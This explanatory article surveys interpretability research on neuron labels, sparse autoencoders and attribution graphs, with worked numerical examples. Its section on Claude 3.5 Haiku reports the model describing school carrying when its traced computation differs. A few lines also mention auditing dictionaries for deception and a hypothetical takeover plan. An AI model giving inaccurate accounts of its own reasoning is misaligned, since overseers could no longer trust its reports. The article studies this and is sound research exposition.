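With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is only about ±4 percentage points. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the two.

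The 2023 score measures how well a label predicts a neuron's activations, while the newer audits measure how closely the neuron's meanings are related. A label like "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean" could score high by predicting activations very well, even though the neuron has four unrelated meanings. A neuron that responds only to references to the Titanic could score low if its label doesn't predict which references activate it most strongly.

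Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend heavily on how strong an activation must be to count. If the audit includes weak activations, his Titanic neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, and a Trump neuron responds to MAGA hats. When he counts only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. He also describes cases in which the tools were at fault. For example, one neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in an encoded format, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded.

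According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who analysed the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined single-meaning neurons too loosely. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The essay recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This may be a sensible way to study networks, but it also makes it easier to reach a high percentage of single-meaning neurons.

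### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, followed on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire.

To test how many activations matter, they first kept only the strongest activations in the selected experts at each token and set the remaining 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. They call this a modest effect, but on the curve fitted earlier to the Qwen2 models, shrinking a model from 72 billion parameters to 40 billion would raise the loss by about as much. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

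Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping these patterns into what they call modes. This is stricter than asking whether the passages that activate a neuron look similar, because two passages can look unrelated and still involve the same computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but they also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

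AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- From the description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
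- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The replacement test is the most informative, because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network needs from the neuron. Telling activating passages from random text is much easier, since random passages are rarely close to the neuron's subject. Success at that is also weak evidence of how well a description would flag activating passages when they are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. The judge would then raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

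Inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group whose work hasn't yet been reviewed, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and found that here too, the result depends on what is counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The group plans to test the 90% claim with its own labelling study.

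In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will respond mostly to code, regardless of how the neuron works. The group hasn't checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also returned to neurons. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This means a researcher needs no more neurons than features to account for a behaviour, though each neuron may still have more than one meaning.

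### What a neuron adds

Labels usually describe what activates a neuron, not what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work they did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream both in questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. Some apparent mixing therefore comes from looking only at the input.

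Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others without adding both at once.

They also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. No single neuron holds such a fact the way one cell of a table holds a count, though a person can still recognise the connection between the fact and many of the contributing neurons.

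In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such readings of neurons are useful. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

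### Labels and combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times reports his worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and nobody could guess this from the labels.

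The number of possible neuron combinations is very large and grows with the model. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. Those 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and the next token activates a different set.

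## Dictionary studies: splitting activations into features

Even if each of the 286,000 active neurons had a perfect label, there would be far too many labels to read at every token. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to describe the activations with only a few directions per token, and hope that each direction will have a single meaning. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these could be the directions in which the network stores its features.

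### Encoder, code and decoder

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some token their activations are x = (3, 4). The autoencoder has a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It processes x as follows:

- The encoder computes a reading for each dictionary entry. It multiplies x by that entry's weights, number by number, sums the products and subtracts a constant. With weights of (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of 0.1, the readings are −1.1, −2.1 and 4.9.
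- ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero. The result, f = (0, 0, 4.9), is the sparse code, so called because most of its numbers are zero.
- The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds the results. This gives the reconstruction x′ = (2.94, 3.92).

Training adjusts the encoder's weights and the decoder's directions to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

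The first part is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation in the code, and λ sets the price. With λ = 0.2, three possible codes for the same x compare like this:

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

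The first two directions can reproduce x exactly, but they need a total activation of 7, while the third needs only 5. Lowering that activation to 4.9 reduces the penalty slightly more than it increases the error, so autoencoders of this kind tend to make features a little too weak. If λ were 10 or more, the code with the lowest sum of error and penalty for this x would be all zeros. Some designs limit the number of active entries directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero.

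Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying what its directions should mean, then label the directions much as they label neurons. They usually call the dictionary's entries "features" too, although it is an open question whether these match any features the network itself uses.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They had first tried to train networks whose neurons each had one meaning by letting very few be active at a time. The neurons still had mixed meanings, for a reason other than superposition. For example, a model might have a single on-or-off neuron to distinguish four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects only the first kind, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and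 the average loss is 3/4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it detects the first two kinds, two tokens remain equally likely in every case and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the training objective favours the mixed neuron.

They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Among the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, the researchers found only one that contained Arabic. Setting the feature to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, although the autoencoder had received no information about the network's predictions. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature.

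Arabic script is an easy case because a program can recognise it. To judge more typical features, one author rated how easy 162 features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one in the passages that activate it most. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but features were also easier to describe than neurons in an automated test using Claude.

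When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the network kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. The number of features therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

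### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude

A one-layer network can't do much, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a useful model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

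One feature in the largest dictionary was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began claiming to be the bridge.

Other features were more abstract. One was active on the name of any function that adds numbers, including one that adds them only by calling another function. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error. Raising its activation on correct code made Claude report an error that wasn't there, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the output the corrected code would produce.

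These interventions show that the directions affect what the model writes in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where activations never reach ten times the maximum. Most of the features also didn't closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

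### A dictionary for a trillion parameters

For much larger models, even collecting the activations takes considerable engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model. In an overnight run, Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Kimi K2's entire training text has about 5,000 times as many tokens but is estimated to take up less than twice as much space. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could process all 3 billion in about six hours.

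Goodfire then trained a dictionary on these activations and used it to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it. The post doesn't give the dictionary's size or any measure of its accuracy, so it shows that the method can run on a model of this size, but not how much of the model the dictionary describes. Goodfire calls the work an initial pass. It used 3 billion activation vectors, fewer than the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used for 512 neurons.

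### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers often measure a dictionary's accuracy by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. Templeton and colleagues report scores of at least 0.65 for all three dictionaries, so the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance.

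Steering experiments can succeed despite this error because they add it back. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used. They calculated the error x − x′, changed one number in the code, decoded the result and added the error. In the two-neuron example, raising the third feature from 4.9 to 10 gives (6, 8), and adding the error of (0.06, 0.08) gives (6.06, 8.08). The part of the activation that the dictionary missed reaches the rest of the model unchanged, so if a steered model still writes good English, that isn't evidence that the dictionary captured how it does so.

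Dictionaries can lack features for concepts the model clearly has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The missing concepts tended to be rare in the text. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Making the dictionary larger doesn't automatically add working features, since 65% of the entries in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be captured in the reconstruction by a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State could together identify New York City.

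### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with good descriptions come from what a network has learned, in which case a network that has learned nothing shouldn't have them. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks. As a control, they also gave the trained network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated token had a different embedding each time.

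For each dictionary, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features of the random networks scored worse than those of the trained ones.

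A random network can pass this test because text is sparse. If each word has its own vector, random layers scramble the vectors but mostly keep different words distinct, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to one word. "Active on the word 'file'" describes such a feature well, even though the network is untrained. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing when they shuffled their network's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

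Heap and colleagues also found a measure that distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than features in earlier layers, but this didn't happen in random networks. Their paper concludes that high description scores can't establish that a dictionary has found something learned, though it may have. They also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which dictionaries from trained networks recovered far more meaningful structure than those from random ones.

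Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They first tested whether autoencoders can recover features when the true features are known. They generated each 100-dimensional activation by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. As in real text, some directions were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder, all with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the TopK type recovered 43%.

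On activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, where nobody knows the true features, they compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they started. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) These are the scores they report:

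| Test | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in the smaller Gemma model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But the small differences in the table mean that dictionaries score only slightly better on the usual tests when they can learn their directions freely. Korznikov and colleagues propose these comparisons as a standard check for new autoencoders, which could also show when a dictionary is good.

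### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If dictionaries contain the network's own features, changing only the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders differing only in seed on the same activations in the same order, and matched each feature in one to a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of up to about 45°.

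In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared between two training runs with different random seeds. In a smaller dictionary for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features appeared in only one run. Some of the unshared features had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary was unrelated. A readable feature found in one run may therefore not appear in another.

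How much the features overlap between runs depends on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries, and a penalty on total activation instead of TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

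Removing unstable features from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features are active less often, and the four-to-one ratio roughly compensates for that. Their descriptions also tended to be about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and kept the most stable, building dictionaries that reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

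They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace, or region of activation space. Each run may divide that subspace up differently. This defence is plausible, but the subspace was large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

### When a feature is a ring

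Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows why an ordinary dictionary breaks such a feature into pieces.

Suppose the ring is a circle with a radius of 1. Two directions at right angles can reach every point exactly if both can be active at once. If only one can be active at a time, then even with negative activations allowed, it takes 16 evenly spaced directions to come within 0.1 of every point, and 158 to come within 0.01. Two runs could place these directions at different points on the circle and reconstruct the months equally well, but their features would not match even though the ring was the same.

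The penalty on total activation can cause splitting even without such a limit, as the two-neuron example shows. Its first two directions can reconstruct any x, yet adding the third lowered the loss from 1.40 to 0.99. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens more generally for features with several dimensions, so an extra direction in the dictionary needn't have a meaning of its own. (The proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders.)

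One proposed dictionary sorts directions into groups. Only a few groups can be active at a time, but all the directions in an active group can be used together. A single group captured the full ring of months in order. The new dictionaries also reduced absorption, a common fault in which a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one responds instead. For example, a feature for words that start with "L" may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. However, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately.

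### Against prompts and probes

A dictionary could be useful for controlling a model even if its features aren't the network's own. *AxBench* (2025) tested this by asking models to follow an ordinary instruction while a steering method pushed them to mention some concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

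score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero in any category makes the whole score zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark's labels, which a language model wrote for Gemma's features, partly caused the poor results. They instead matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches that also seemed suitable for steering. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. These changes brought the dictionaries close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but they still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair competitor, since developers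 train these models to follow instructions. Their improvement depended on human labels, although one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it doesn't need labels.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well dictionary features could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The features did worse than linear probes, which take little compute to train. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

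*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, reports a similar result across many datasets. Dictionary features sometimes outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted the dictionaries to outperform other methods, but early successes kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare against.

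### Finding what nobody was looking for

These comparisons all begin with a concept that someone has already named. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of it, whereas a dictionary can find features nobody asked for, such as one for functions that add numbers. This is probably the best remaining argument for dictionaries, but there is little evidence that they find such concepts better than simpler tools do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested dictionaries on detecting poor-quality data and misleading correlations in datasets. The results looked promising until simple methods did about as well.

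Probes and interventions share some of the problems of dictionaries. If researchers search enough directions in a large network, they can find one that fits almost any concept, even when the weights are random, so these methods need random baselines too. Dictionaries can also provide causal evidence as well as correlations, because researchers can change a feature and observe the effect on the output.

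Researchers have used dictionaries to find many readable directions, and adjusting some of them changes a model's output as expected from their labels. But nobody has shown that a dictionary is complete or that its entries are the units a network computes with. This matters most when an auditor searches a dictionary for something, such as a particular kind of deception, and finds no matching feature. The model may not represent that concept, but the concept may also be too rare to have its own feature, spread over several others, or part of the reconstruction error.

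## Circuit studies: tracing a computation in a large model

Suppose an auditor finds a feature for deception in a dictionary, and it is active while a model writes an answer. The auditor still doesn't know what activated the feature or whether it affected the answer. To find out, researchers have to follow the computation from feature to feature until it reaches the output. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

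The two-layer mechanism behind induction heads and the circular method for addition modulo 113 are both circuits, but each does a single, simple job. In March 2025, two papers from Anthropic tried to find circuits in a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how a model arrives at one token on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

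### A stand-in for the feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layers are hard to trace because many neurons each contribute a little to each result. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced these layers with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can take the layer's place.

In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the predicted output is

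output₃ = D₁→₃ a₁ + D₂→₃ a₂ + D₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and the matrix D₁→₃ holds the direction each of those features adds at layer 3. Training balances the error against a penalty on active features, as with a sparse autoencoder.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but the real model may well build up the concept over several layers. With separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues also saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, which the cross-layer version did not show.

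To test the transcoder, the researchers substituted it for all the feed-forward layers of a small research model with 18 layers and checked whether the most probable next token stayed the same. With 10 million features, the token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens, is probably higher. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model, even though the Haiku transcoder used more features per token (235 instead of 88).

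### Drawing the graph

The researchers can't use a stand-in to explain the real model's prediction if the two often predict different tokens. For each prompt, they therefore also run the real model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back to the stand-in as fixed numbers. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the vectors at their values from the real run. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the model, but it would do so however inaccurate the transcoder was.

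Freezing makes the calculation much simpler. Between one feature and the next, the only remaining operations are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so each feature has a definite effect on each later one:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to t is the sum of these effects, and t becomes active if the input exceeds a threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". With made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive:

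| Source | Activation × weight | Effect | Share of the total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 × 1.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Transcoder error | fixed | −0.5 | 10% |

The input is 4.0. If the threshold is 3.5, the feature becomes active, but neither "Texas" nor "say a capital" would have been enough alone. The last column shows how much each source matters, regardless of sign. If the token "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to this feature has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding the strengths of all paths between two points gives the influence of one on the other. The network of features, tokens, errors and effects is called an attribution graph.

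Transcoder errors have no inputs in the graph, so any path that leads back to one ends there without an explanation. In an example that Ameisen and colleagues consider representative, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% came from these errors.

### From millions of effects to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the features with the least influence on the output, then measure completeness, which is roughly the share of the inputs to important features that the remaining graph accounts for. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, they got these results:

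| Points kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Their default setting keeps 55 points in this case. They then label the features by hand and merge those with similar roles. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's initial mattered here.

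They tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The completeness scores therefore apply only to the larger graphs, and readers have to judge the published diagrams by other evidence.

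### Changing the real model

The main evidence comes from interventions. If the graph correctly describes how the model reached "Austin", changing the state inside the model should change the capital it names. Lindsey and colleagues turned down the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A stored sentence about Dallas and Austin can't explain this result. The graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped the state, and the model seems to have used both routes.

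Some of these tests are less demanding than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with the real model more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the influencing feature. When they made the same change in the real model and the corrected stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and after many layers the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong. Short steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, unless an intervention confirms the whole chain.

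Frozen attention is another weakness, because the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. When Haiku completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" ("small"), the graph couldn't show an important link between the features for opposites and those for "large", because the link ran through the choice of where to attend. Lindsey and colleagues call the case a kind of counterexample to their method.

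The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Others can now check the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

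### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because we know the right answer and several ways to get it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it computed the answer, 95. To see what each feature does, they recorded its activation on all 10,000 prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to the size of the sum makes a diagonal stripe on a 100 × 100 grid of these prompts, and one that responds to last digits makes a regular pattern of dots.

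The graph for 36 + 59 had several paths running in parallel. Two of them do most of the work in the researchers' simplified account:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | Step in the middle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | about 36, about 60 | "about 36 plus about 60" | the sum is about 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | the sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. The rough path can be off by up to four either way without causing a mistake. A third path of intermediate precision helps narrow down the answer's size.

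The middle step is a small lookup table. There are only 55 pairs of last digits if order doesn't matter, while a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. Haiku has apparently memorised something like the single-digit addition table that children learn, and uses it for much larger sums.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs this step. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from two digits. Because its input is a contribution from the first digit plus one from the second,

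input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a feature responds when its total input, including any constant, is above zero. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the inputs for those two pairs have a positive sum. Each digit contributes separately, so the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same sum, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which ends in 5. A feature for a single pair of last digits avoids this problem, and a later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can combine the pairs that lead to 5.

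The interventions mostly fit this account. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size of the answer but didn't affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens but added 9 to 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, but by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The account describes the main paths correctly but isn't precise enough to predict every result.

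The same lookup features work outside arithmetic problems. One of them became active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature does addition, since a citation doesn't look like an arithmetic problem.

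### What Haiku reports about its method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph has no carrying step. They also graphed the conversation containing this question and found the same kinds of feature as before.

A likely reason is that the two abilities come from different parts of the training. The training text contains many explanations of how to add, so a model can learn to write one. It also contains many correct sums, and to lower the loss on those, the model must learn a method that gives the right token, but next-token prediction does not require that method to match the explanations.

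The graph could still have missed a carrying step in the attention layers or the transcoder's errors. The researchers could disturb the rough size and the last digit separately, which is better evidence against carrying. The 98 in the suppression test is not evidence against it, because adding 39 and 59 on paper also gives 98. If Haiku had written out the steps before answering, it might have used the school method, since each written digit would have become part of the context for the next.

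### Heuristics or a helix

Two other studies give seemingly different accounts of addition in language models. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that are each only partly informative. One neuron may respond when the sum falls in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest total score.

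In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that a model's vector for a number contains the number's size along one direction and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the small network that learned addition modulo 113. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5, such as the correct sum, 95.

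A simple calculation shows how both accounts can be true. Suppose a neuron receives three waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2, each highest when the sum ends in 5. Its total input depends on the last digit of the sum:

| Last digit of the sum | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the three waves | 3.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

If the neuron subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero, it is active only when the sum ends in 5. Someone who studied this neuron would call it a heuristic for last digits, but they would find rotations if they studied its inputs.

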